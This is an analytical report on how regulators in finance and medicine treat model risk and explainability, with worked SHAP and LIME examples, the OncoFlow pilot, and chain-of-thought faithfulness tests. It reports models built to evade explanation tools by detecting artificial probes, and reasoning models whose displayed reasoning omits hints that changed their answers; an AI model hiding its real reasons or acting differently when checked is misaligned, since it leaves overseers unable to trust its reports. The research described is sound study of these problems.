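The 2026 American guidance replaced guidance from 2011. It keeps much of the substance, including effective challenge and outcomes analysis, but the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) set no size threshold in 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation set one of $1 billion when it adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

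Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies withdrew other documents at the same time, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and its handbook on model risk. The 2021 edition of that handbook was one of the few official texts to deal with explainability directly. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, when a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the handbook required a check on whether the model was explainable enough for its particular use. The 2026 guidance suggests interpretability measures but has no equivalent requirement.

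The model risk guidance excludes both generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Sullivan & Cromwell point out that banks' use of these systems is still subject to supervision, because their general duties to manage risk still apply. The agencies plan to request information on how banks use these models. Meanwhile, bankers must sort out many of the difficulties alone, according to the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The exclusion could affect even an ordinary credit score if a language model summarises applicants' bank statements for the scoring model.

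| Text | Firms it covers | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2011 | Banks | Withdrawn in April 2026 | Not mentioned |
| US guidance, 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Current, but not enforceable | Covered, except generative and agentic AI |
| PRA principles, 2023 | Banks with permission to use their own models for capital | In force since May 2024 | Covered along with other models |
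| Canada's Guideline E-23, 2025 | Federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | Takes effect in May 2027 | Covered explicitly |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines, 2026 | All financial institutions | Take effect in October 2027 | Their whole subject |
| International insurance supervisors' paper, 2025 | Insurers, through their supervisors | Advice on applying existing principles | Its whole subject |

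The texts also differ on models that are hard to explain. The PRA treats a lack of explainability as adding to a model's complexity, which can raise its risk rating. In the 2023 draft of E-23, Canada's banking and insurance supervisor expected validators to ensure that the relevant people could understand the model. In the draft it published for comment in November 2025, Singapore's central bank asked firms to rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Unlike the United States, Singapore included generative AI and AI agents.

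The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, as summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, gives the most practical advice. An insurer could use only simple systems, or use a complex one only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional model. It could also pair a complex system with feature-attribution tools such as SHAP and LIME. If these tools cannot explain the system well enough, the insurer should consider other safeguards, such as human oversight, and document them. A system that cannot cope with unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

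### The FCA's reliance on existing rules

The FCA has decided against new regulations for AI. It will rely instead on its expectations about governance, its rules on senior managers' accountability, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers (FOW, 2026). One advantage is that lenders cannot escape these rules by arguing that their software is not AI. The drawback is that they have to work out for themselves what a general duty means for a particular model.

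In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach as "wait-and-see" and warned that it exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving firms more AI guidance*. The committee wanted practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA also commissioned the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance. The Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime will not change after the review, but A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI, according to its *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

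The FCA's guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), came out on 19 October. It collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the FCA's supervision, contact with firms and testing schemes. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, whose analysis appears in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the guidance concentrates on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the FCA's examples and to have evidence ready.

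David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the document sheds little light on what the FCA expects. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* cites other lawyers who warned that the FCA is ready to act on failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. If Rundle and these lawyers are right, firms may face enforcement over standards they still find unclear. Examples can show a lender what the FCA approves of elsewhere, but the lender must still judge whether its own model gives borrowers good outcomes.

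### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union wrote new rules, the AI Act, which class systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The provider of such a system will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use counts as the provider.

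These duties will apply from 2 December 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026. One reason was a lack of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Under the Act, a firm that follows the official standard for a requirement is presumed to comply with it. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

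European banks welcomed the delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, although the duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot still applied from August 2026 (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and have only given Brussels more time.

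When the duties begin, lenders will largely assess themselves. For credit scoring, the Act provides for an internal check by the provider, with no outside body like those that certify many medical devices. The Act will therefore produce more records, but the firm that wants to use the model will still write the account of it, which is the main weakness of a bank's existing file.

### Whether a strict reading would exclude complex models

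Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue in a September 2025 paper that it would be hard for complex AI models to comply with existing guidance on model risk if supervisors read it strictly. The paper was published by the Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. Most of the guidance does not use the word "explainability" but implicitly requires it. Directors are expected to understand a model well enough to challenge it, documentation to set out its logic, and validators to judge whether its design is sound. In a deep neural network, thousands of parameters or more interact, so no one can conclusively attribute an output to particular inputs, and a validator who took the requirements literally could not approve the model.

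Risk ratings make the problem worse. A model that is hard to explain tends to get a higher rating, which brings stricter demands, including demands to understand the model. Dutch regulators have pointed out a further obstacle for capital models. Their estimates must be "plausible and intuitive", yet an AI model's estimate may defy intuition and be more accurate than a traditional model's. It is also unclear when a model that updates itself on new data has changed enough to need a fresh review.

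Under the paper's proposed adjustments, supervisors would scale their demands for explanation to the risk of each use, so a bank would have to explain a credit model more fully than a tool that sorts internal documents. Developers would justify choosing a complex model by testing it against simpler ones in various scenarios. If the complex model did "unambiguously and significantly better" but fell somewhat short of the standard for explanation, a supervisor could allow it with safeguards. These could include human oversight, frequent tests of whether the model gives consistent results (some run by outsiders), and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions. For high-impact uses, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly if it found a serious flaw.

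One proposed compromise for models that calculate capital is that supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of risk and exposure, or apply a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. Suppose a bank's loans count as $100 million of risk-weighted assets under the standard rules but only $55 million under its own model. The Basel III floor is 72.5% of the standard figure, so the bank would have to use $72.5 million. At a minimum capital ratio of 8%, it would need $5.8 million of capital instead of $4.4 million. If the floor for AI models were 90%, it would need $7.2 million. A floor limits the damage if a model underestimates losses and reduces the bank's incentive to choose such a model, but it doesn't make the model more accurate or easier to understand.

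### The case against relaxing

The trade-off between accuracy and explanation may be smaller than the proposal assumes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note an alternative view, from Canada's supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones. In the personal loan example, the gain was two percentage points. The proposed comparison with simpler models would identify cases like this if the validator builds a strong simpler model, but a bank that has already spent millions on the complex model might accept a weak one.

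A good record also reflects the conditions in which the bank collected it. A model that outperformed others from 2022 to 2025 might depend on a pattern that would disappear in a recession. Someone who understood the model might spot this in advance, whereas monitoring and circuit breakers work only after results have started to go wrong. By then the bank may have made thousands of bad loans, which it cannot take back. Switzerland's financial regulator has raised a more basic objection, that nobody can critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce.

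Insurance supervisors worry that unlawful discrimination could go undetected in an opaque model. A firm that can't explain its model's decisions can still look for some discrimination by comparing refusal rates and errors between groups, but it has to know which groups to compare.

The proposal is easier to defend where mistakes show up quickly and the firm can reverse them. If a fraud detector blocks genuine payments, customers will complain within hours and the bank can release the money. Mistakes in a mortgage model may take years to appear. Supervisors could reasonably accept safeguards instead of a full explanation for the fraud detector but require the explanation for the mortgage model, even if both were equally complex. The American agencies have since given validators more freedom in how they assess complex models, but did not attach the specific safeguards the paper proposes, such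 as circuit breakers.

### Models from outside suppliers

Many firms cannot assemble a full file because they did not build the model. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, half the respondents only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because they relied on third-party models. Suppliers' secrecy can also prevent the independent validation that some countries require.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues show that authorities have responded in different ways. The 2011 US guidance accepted that a bank might have to rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which tests how the output changes when an input is changed. Japan's regulator allows validation based on the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. Applied literally,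 the Emirati rule would exclude almost any product built on a large language model, since firms may never know what data those models were trained on.

A lender can still test a credit score it buys from a supplier without seeing the code. It could score last year's borrowers and compare the scores with actual defaults. But if the supplier trained the model on credit bureau records that included those borrowers, the score would look more accurate than it is, and the lender might have no way to know. The lender would also need to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model. It can therefore gather its own evidence about outcomes, but what it learns about how the supplier built the model depends largely on what the supplier will disclose.

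The FCA, like Singapore's central bank, holds the buyer of an AI system responsible. In its October report, it warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*). It has also reminded firms that use agentic AI that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, 2026, *FCA warning on agentic AI*). This gives a bank a reason to demand better information before signing a contract, although a small lender has little bargaining power against a large technology company.

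A shared supplier also creates a risk that supervisors can't see in any single bank's file. If twenty lenders buy the same score and it underrates people who have recently moved to the country, all twenty may misjudge the same applicant. Each lender could have validated the score competently and found an error small enough to tolerate. Only somebody who compared the files, most likely a supervisor, would see that the lenders shared the same error and that these applicants had no alternative among them.

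## Explanations and displayed reasoning in rules and guidance

Explanations of AI systems serve several regulatory purposes. A borrower who is refused credit may have a right to know why. In the United States, some medical software is exempt from regulation if doctors can check the basis of its advice. A company may offer a regulator an explanation as evidence that a product is safe. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may not serve another, because not all of them require it to describe accurately how the system reached its output.

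### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, or explain how to obtain them, normally within 30 days. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements the Act. A lender cannot simply reply that the applicant's score was too low.

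The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This comes close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. If the application passed the automated scoring but a loan officer then refused it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed.

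The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. The CFPB does not require a set number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. An accurate letter can therefore leave the applicant unsure what to change.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied the duty to opaque models. Lenders could not use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand their own model was no defence. In a note to the circular, the CFPB wrote that methods that explain a model after it has produced its output only approximate the model, so a lender had to be able to validate the approximation. The CFPB thought this might be impossible for less interpretable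 models.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The Act, the regulation and the official interpretation still require accurate reasons, whatever technology the lender uses. But the withdrawal removed the agency's explicit warning that lenders must check an explanation method against the model.

The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* do not affect the duty to give reasons. One change removes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the rule with a neutral-looking practice that harmed a protected group more than others. A borrower can still learn which factors counted, but can no longer use Regulation B to challenge a factor merely because it excludes far more of one group than another.

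It is less certain whether bank examiners will look closely at the reasons. In November 2026 the OCC was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, complained that the framework ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already provides much of the guarantee of an explanation. The audits would add more, because an auditor, unlike an applicant, could compare the stated reasons with the model.

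From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A customer could then spot a wrong salary without knowing how the model had weighed it. But if the model used several hundred facts, the data alone would not show which ones mattered.

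### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system, such as a bank, must answer if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right probably has little force over credit scoring until December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply. The article does not prescribe a method of explanation, so a bank might try to satisfy it by describing where the score fits into its procedure, without explaining the score.

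The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in an Austrian case. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not.

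The American rule and the European ruling both concern how an application was actually decided. A letter giving plausible reasons would satisfy neither unless the lender could connect those reasons to the calculation that produced the refusal.

### Medical advice that a clinician can check

In 2016 Congress decided that some software for health professionals is not a medical device, so its maker does not need the FDA's authorisation. To qualify, the software must use medical information to support a professional's decisions, and must not analyse medical images or signals. Software that advises patients does not qualify. The software must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

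The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. It recommends that makers meet the last condition by describing in plain language the software's purpose, the inputs it needs, its underlying logic, and the data and studies behind it. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient information. The FDA doubts that a clinician can independently review a recommendation in an emergency, so software for urgent decisions generally remains regulated. Before the revision, the FDA expected exempt software to offer several options. It now does not intend to enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

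This condition does not strictly require a faithful explanation. If a program recommends a drug and quotes the relevant guideline, a doctor can read the guideline, look at the patient's results and decide whether the advice is right, even if the program reached its answer some other way. The doctor needs a basis that they can check against something outside the program, and fluent reasoning with no sources gives them much less to check.

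The exemption determines whether the FDA reviews a product at all, so a maker that presents its product's reasoning well may face less scrutiny than one that does not. Being exempt does not indicate how good the product's advice is. Exempting products on this basis is reasonable if doctors check the advice, but risky if they mostly read the explanation and agree.

### Explanations in support of a safety claim

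British law on medical devices does not mention explainability, transparency or interpretability, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The agency notes that many devices in use, including some in high-risk settings, are not fully explainable. Under BS/AAMI 34971, a technical standard on managing the risks of machine learning, makers of opaque systems should justify the opacity and reduce the risks in other ways. A maker can therefore offer an explanation as part of its safety evidence without having to show that the whole system is explainable.

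Financial supervisors also use explanations to judge whether a model is sound. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that Switzerland's regulator examines explainability more closely when a firm must justify decisions to clients, investors or auditors. Its assessment covers what drives a model's results and how the model behaves under different conditions. The second part tests behaviour and does not rely on the firm's own account of the model.

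Supervisors have few shared tools for such checks, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) acknowledges that they have no common, practical playbook. In *Project Noor*, the BIS's innovation arm is working with the FCA and Hong Kong's central banking authority to build a prototype that would let supervisors examine firms' models independently. The project will not set standards, and firms will remain responsible for explaining their models.

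### How feature attribution works

The best-known tool for such explanations is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. In the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey, SHAP and simpler measures of feature importance were the methods British financial firms used most, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report. SHAP builds on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among its members. In SHAP the "members" are a model's inputs, and the "proceeds" are the difference between its prediction for one person and its average prediction. The share of input *i* is:

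φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*. v(S) is the model's average prediction given only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is the change in that average when *i* is added. The first bracket is a weight that makes every order of adding the inputs count equally.

Take a lender's model with two inputs, income and existing debts, and an applicant with a low income and high debts:

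| What the model knows about the applicant | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Income only | 14% |
| Debts only | 16% |
| Income and debts | 30% |

If the model receives income first, income adds 4 percentage points and debts then add 16. If it receives debts first, they add 6 points and income then adds 14. With two inputs, each order has a weight of one half, so income gets (4 + 14) / 2 = 9 points and debts get (6 + 16) / 2 = 11. Together they account for the full 20-point difference between this applicant and the average.

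The lender could truthfully list debts first and income second. Debts alone add 6 points and income alone adds 4, but another 10 appear only when both are present. SHAP splits those 10 points equally, so it assigns 11 points to debts. If the applicant cut their debts to a typical level, the prediction would actually fall by about 16 points, so a SHAP value is a poor guide to what someone would gain by changing one thing.

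Most real models cannot leave an input blank, so SHAP typically fills the gaps with other applicants' values and averages the results. This can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job, and the explanation then depends partly on the model's output for them. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, and several hundred have too many to compute one by one, so the software has to estimate each input's share unless the model's structure allows a shortcut.

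The reasons a lender gives can also depend on the comparison group. Regulation B accepts two ways of choosing reasons from a credit score, and any other method with substantially similar results. The lender may find where the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. For example, a scorecard might give an applicant 20 points for income and 10 for length of residence. If all applicants average 35 and 15, the gaps are 15 and 5, so income is the main reason. If those who only just passed average 25 and 22, the gaps are 5 and 12, so length of residence is the main reason.

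On a scorecard that adds up points, SHAP gives the same result as the comparison with all applicants. Both sets of reasons in this example are accurate because each is based on a different comparison. When there are dozens of factors and room for about four reasons, the lender's choice of comparison can determine which reasons the applicant sees.

LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes many slightly altered copies of one application, has the model score them, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they show which inputs affect the score for applications similar to the original. Unlike SHAP values, they need not add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

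LIME and SHAP can give different explanations for the same refusal. Suppose a model penalises everyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and the applicant's debts are at 60%. LIME might test values between 55% and 65%, detect no change in the score, and give debts no weight. SHAP would compare the applicant with others, most of whom have debts below 40%, and give debts a large weight. A lender that used only LIME could leave the real reason for the refusal out of its letter.

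### What can go wrong with an explanation

LIME's failure on the debt limit is an example of an unfaithful explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn that explanations can be unstable, meaning that a small change in the data can produce a drastically different explanation. For example, two applicants whose incomes differ by £100 might receive the same score but different reasons for it. An explanation that holds for one set of people may also fail for a wider population.

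A firm could exploit these weaknesses deliberately. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can detect the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP feed it, because they differ from real ones. They built models that discriminated against real people but switched to a non-discriminatory rule for the artificial cases, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination. A supervisor who suspected this would have to test the model on real applications rather than rely on the firm's charts.

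Language models add a further problem because they can explain themselves in ordinary prose. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these explanations may resemble human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion. They trace the practice to chain-of-thought prompting, in which people at first wrote out worked reasoning for a model to imitate. Newer models produce such reasoning without an example. Because a model picks each word partly at random, it may also give a different answer and rationale when someone repeats the question. Anthropic researchers have traced some of the intermediate steps inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe this as a partial view.

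### OncoFlow's displayed reasoning

During the AI Airlock pilot, the MHRA examined displayed reasoning in OncoFlow, a decision-support tool for the teams of specialists who meet to plan cancer treatment. One part of the tool extracts facts from medical reports and writes a structured summary. The other matches the patient to treatment guidelines. The clinicians make the decision.

The MHRA's report describes how the company tested the tool on breast cancer, using 9,000 pathology reports and 3,000 radiology reports from Barts Health NHS Trust in London. Hospital staff removed patients' identities, and clinical labels served as the correct answers. The company used 80% of the data for training, 10% for testing and 10% for validation. It compared hand-written rules, a language model trained further on clinical data, and a hybrid that used rules for simple facts such as dates and a language model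 for harder ones, such as whether the cancer had spread.

Rules alone did poorly. They could find dates and numbers but not connect findings across reports written in different styles. The best configuration extracted relevant information with up to 90% accuracy, and DeepSeek R1 was the strongest of the language models. A summary of ten facts, each with a 90% chance of being right, would contain one mistake on average.

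For treatment matching, the company had the model retrieve passages from guidelines before answering. The best version found the relevant British and European guidelines with 92% accuracy and matched cancer drug protocols with 100% accuracy. The tool still produced unsupported statements at a rate of 3.4%, and it tended to overgeneralise where the guidelines had gaps. When retrieval failed or the cancer was rare, it risked making confident but unsupported suggestions. The company had the tool flag uncertain outputs for human review.

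The company also tried several kinds of explanation. One method, SHAP, ranked distant spread of the cancer and HER2 status, a tumour property that affects drug choice, as the strongest influences on data extraction. Another, LIME, ranked lymph node involvement, the location of suspicious nodes and tumour size highest for treatment suggestions. These results neither confirm nor contradict each other, because the company applied the two methods to different tasks.

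The company then added a "reasoning" feature, which required the model to set out the steps it took to produce an output. The MHRA reports that this had a significant benefit because it made possible sources of error easier to trace. A clinician who read "no spread to other organs" in the steps could check the scan report and find that the model had missed a sentence. The steps would be useful for this even if they did not accurately record the model's processing.

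The report describes no test of whether the displayed reasoning was faithful. The company set out to verify explainability by looking for "clear, comprehensible, and consistent justifications", but a false account could have all three qualities. The company could have run a basic check by changing the HER2 result in a report and seeing whether the recommendation and the stated reasons changed together. Researchers have run more demanding tests on other language models.

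The company surveyed 16 clinicians about what they wanted from such tools, and 12 rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a brief summary. All wanted text combined with visuals, and 15 valued knowing how the model weighted clinical features. Nobody wanted the tool to leave out its uncertainty, and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without supporting reasoning.

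Sixteen people are too few to represent British cancer specialists, but their answers are consistent enough to suggest real demand. The answers are evidence of what clinicians would like to see, but not of whether the displayed steps were true or whether reading them led to better decisions. The MHRA also had no access to the test data, so it could not verify the dataset behind the accuracy figures.

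### What the MHRA's workshop made of it

On 18 March 2025 the MHRA used OncoFlow as a case study in a virtual workshop with clinicians, academics, companies and health bodies. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports their views and is not formal policy. Participants thought model reasoning was a useful starting point in both routine and complex cases. They thought it might take time to read at first, but less as teams got to know the tool. They wanted a short summary with more detail on request, and reasoning that showed which sources, if any, had been omitted. They pointed out that a tool that reads only medical records will miss things a clinician learns by talking to the patient, such as social circumstances and preferences.

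The workshop report introduces model reasoning as "showing how the AI thinks", which assumes that the displayed steps are the ones the AI actually followed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution against assuming this of language models. Participants did ask how much effort people should spend on checking that a machine's "reasoning" is not flawed. Some warned against having another AI do the checking, because if the two disagreed, nobody would know which was right, and both might be wrong.

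They were more openly sceptical of SHAP and LIME, which rely on models of their own that also need explaining. They suggested comparing several methods, since agreement might indicate reliability, and checking explanations against what experienced clinicians find plausible. Checking with clinicians could catch an absurd explanation, but it could also favour the wrong one. If a model had relied on which hospital produced a report, clinicians would find that true explanation less plausible than a false one based on tumour size.

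After the pilot, the MHRA recommended that guidance encourage explanations suited to the clinical question, the risk and the time available. Where appropriate, a system should communicate what informed a decision and what it excluded, and the MHRA lists model reasoning as one way to do this. Its recommendations do not include a test of whether the system's account is correct.

### Performance or interpretability

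If explanations are this unreliable, regulators could stop asking for them and judge opaque systems by their results, or they could require systems that people can understand directly.

The philosopher London (2019) defends the first course in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Medicine already depends on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Persuasive theories have also misled doctors. In the 1980s they gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were known to precede sudden death. A trial then found that the drugs increased deaths. On this view, a well-tested black box is safer than a less accurate model with a persuasive explanation.

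Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current methods cannot reliably explain a decision about an individual patient. A heat map may show which part of a chest X-ray influenced a model's output without showing which feature in that area mattered. Clinicians tend to assume it was the abnormality they would have noticed themselves. The paper supports using explanations to find faults across many cases, but advises against making them a condition of clinical use. It recommends thorough validation instead, including tests at other hospitals.

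Rudin (2019), a computer scientist, agrees that after-the-fact explanations are unreliable but draws the opposite conclusion in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace the model, and that any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin proposes barring black boxes from high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version would require sellers of black boxes to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

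Rudin also denies that interpretability usually requires giving up accuracy, at least where the data consist of meaningful items such as income and missed payments. In a 2018 loan-data competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin's team entered an interpretable model that performed about as well as the black boxes. The workshop report likewise calls the trade-off a myth.

OncoFlow is a partial counterexample, because its simple rules failed at reading medical reports. Defenders of opaque systems can fairly reply that there may be no interpretable model that can handle free text and images. Interpretability also has limits. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a decision tree with 500 branches is readable in principle but not in practice.

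A 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues gives Rudin's side a good answer to the claim that validation is enough. It described models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. In the data, asthma appeared to lower the risk, but only because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would score well on old records, which contain the same pattern, and could then lead hospitals to send asthmatic patients home. The researchers noticed the error because they could read one of the models.

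A proper trial would probably reveal the harm too, as London could reply, but such trials are rare. The case for judging medical AI on performance depends on better evidence than most makers have published.

Rudin's approach looks stronger for credit scoring, because the data suit interpretable models, the law requires lenders to give accurate reasons, and lenders cannot observe how refused applicants would have repaid. For software that reads scans or medical reports, requiring interpretability could reduce accuracy considerably, so it makes more sense for regulators to demand better trials. In both fields, Rudin's milder proposal would help regulators find out what an opaque model gains over an interpretable one.

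### Whether displayed reasoning counts as proof

The published rules and guidance of the FDA, the MHRA, the CFPB and the EU neither accept displayed reasoning as proof of good conduct nor formally reject it. A reviewer may have accepted or rejected it in a confidential file.

The MHRA has come closest to endorsing displayed reasoning as evidence. It lists model reasoning as a way to make a system more transparent, but this is a recommendation about what to show users. The CFPB came closest to rejecting it in 2022, when it warned lenders that they must validate approximate explanations, but the agency has since withdrawn that warning. An American lender can still use a language model to draft its refusal letters, but a letter violates Regulation B if its stated reasons, however convincing, are not the ones that led to the refusal.

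## Experiments on whether displayed reasoning is faithful

A language model produces an answer through billions of arithmetic operations, and nobody can yet compare these line by line with the reasoning the model displays. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. For example, they change a clue in the question or a step in the reasoning, then check whether the answer and the stated reasons respond as they would if the reasoning accurately described how the model reached its answer.

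### The hint test

In the most common experiment, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a clue that points to a different answer. The clue might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the clue probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. The score counts only these switches:

score = switches whose reasoning mentions the clue ÷ all switches to the clue's answer

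Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions, 200 answers switch to the one the clue suggests, and the reasoning mentions the clue in 50 of those cases. The score is 50/200, or 25%. The score excludes the other 800 questions because an answer that did not switch gives no sign that the clue mattered.

Some of the 200 switches may be accidents, since a model can answer differently when a question is repeated. The clue had no influence to report in those cases, so counting them lowers the score unfairly. The researcher can estimate the number of accidents from switches to answers the clue did not suggest. With four options, two are neither the original answer nor the clue's. If 60 answers moved to those two, or about 30 to each, then about 30 probably moved to the clue's answer by chance too. That leaves about 170 switches caused by the clue, and a corrected score of 50/170, or 29%.

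The correction assumes that accidental switches spread evenly over the options and that the reasoning behind an accidental switch never mentions the clue. It matters most for models whose answers often change by chance. If 300 answers had moved to the two unrelated options, chance would account for 150 of the 200 switches, leaving 50, and the same 50 mentions would give a score of 100%.

Scores also depend on how researchers decide whether the reasoning mentions the clue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave scores up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a language model as the judge. It agreed with their own reading 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Agreement was high because most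 of the reasoning did not mention the clue, so the judge could usually be right without being good at spotting mentions.

### Results for reasoning models

In 2025, Anthropic ran the best-known hint test, adding six kinds of hint to exam questions from two public benchmarks. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation can still omit what changed the answer.

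Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a clue and once with each of the six clues. The scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. The models scored only 53.9% on mentioning clues that invited them to agree with somebody's opinion. This is worrying in medicine, where a doctor may type in a suspected diagnosis along with the symptoms.

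Many models write a long draft before the final answer that the user reads. When Young searched for keywords, about 87.5% of the drafts acknowledged the clue, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. A company that tested only the drafts could report a high score for a product whose users rarely learn what influenced its answers.

The score also depends heavily on the clue. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test but 59% in another that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Young reports that in a third experiment, on logic puzzles, the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful clues and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single faithfulness percentage in a company's file would mean little unless the company also said which clues it used.

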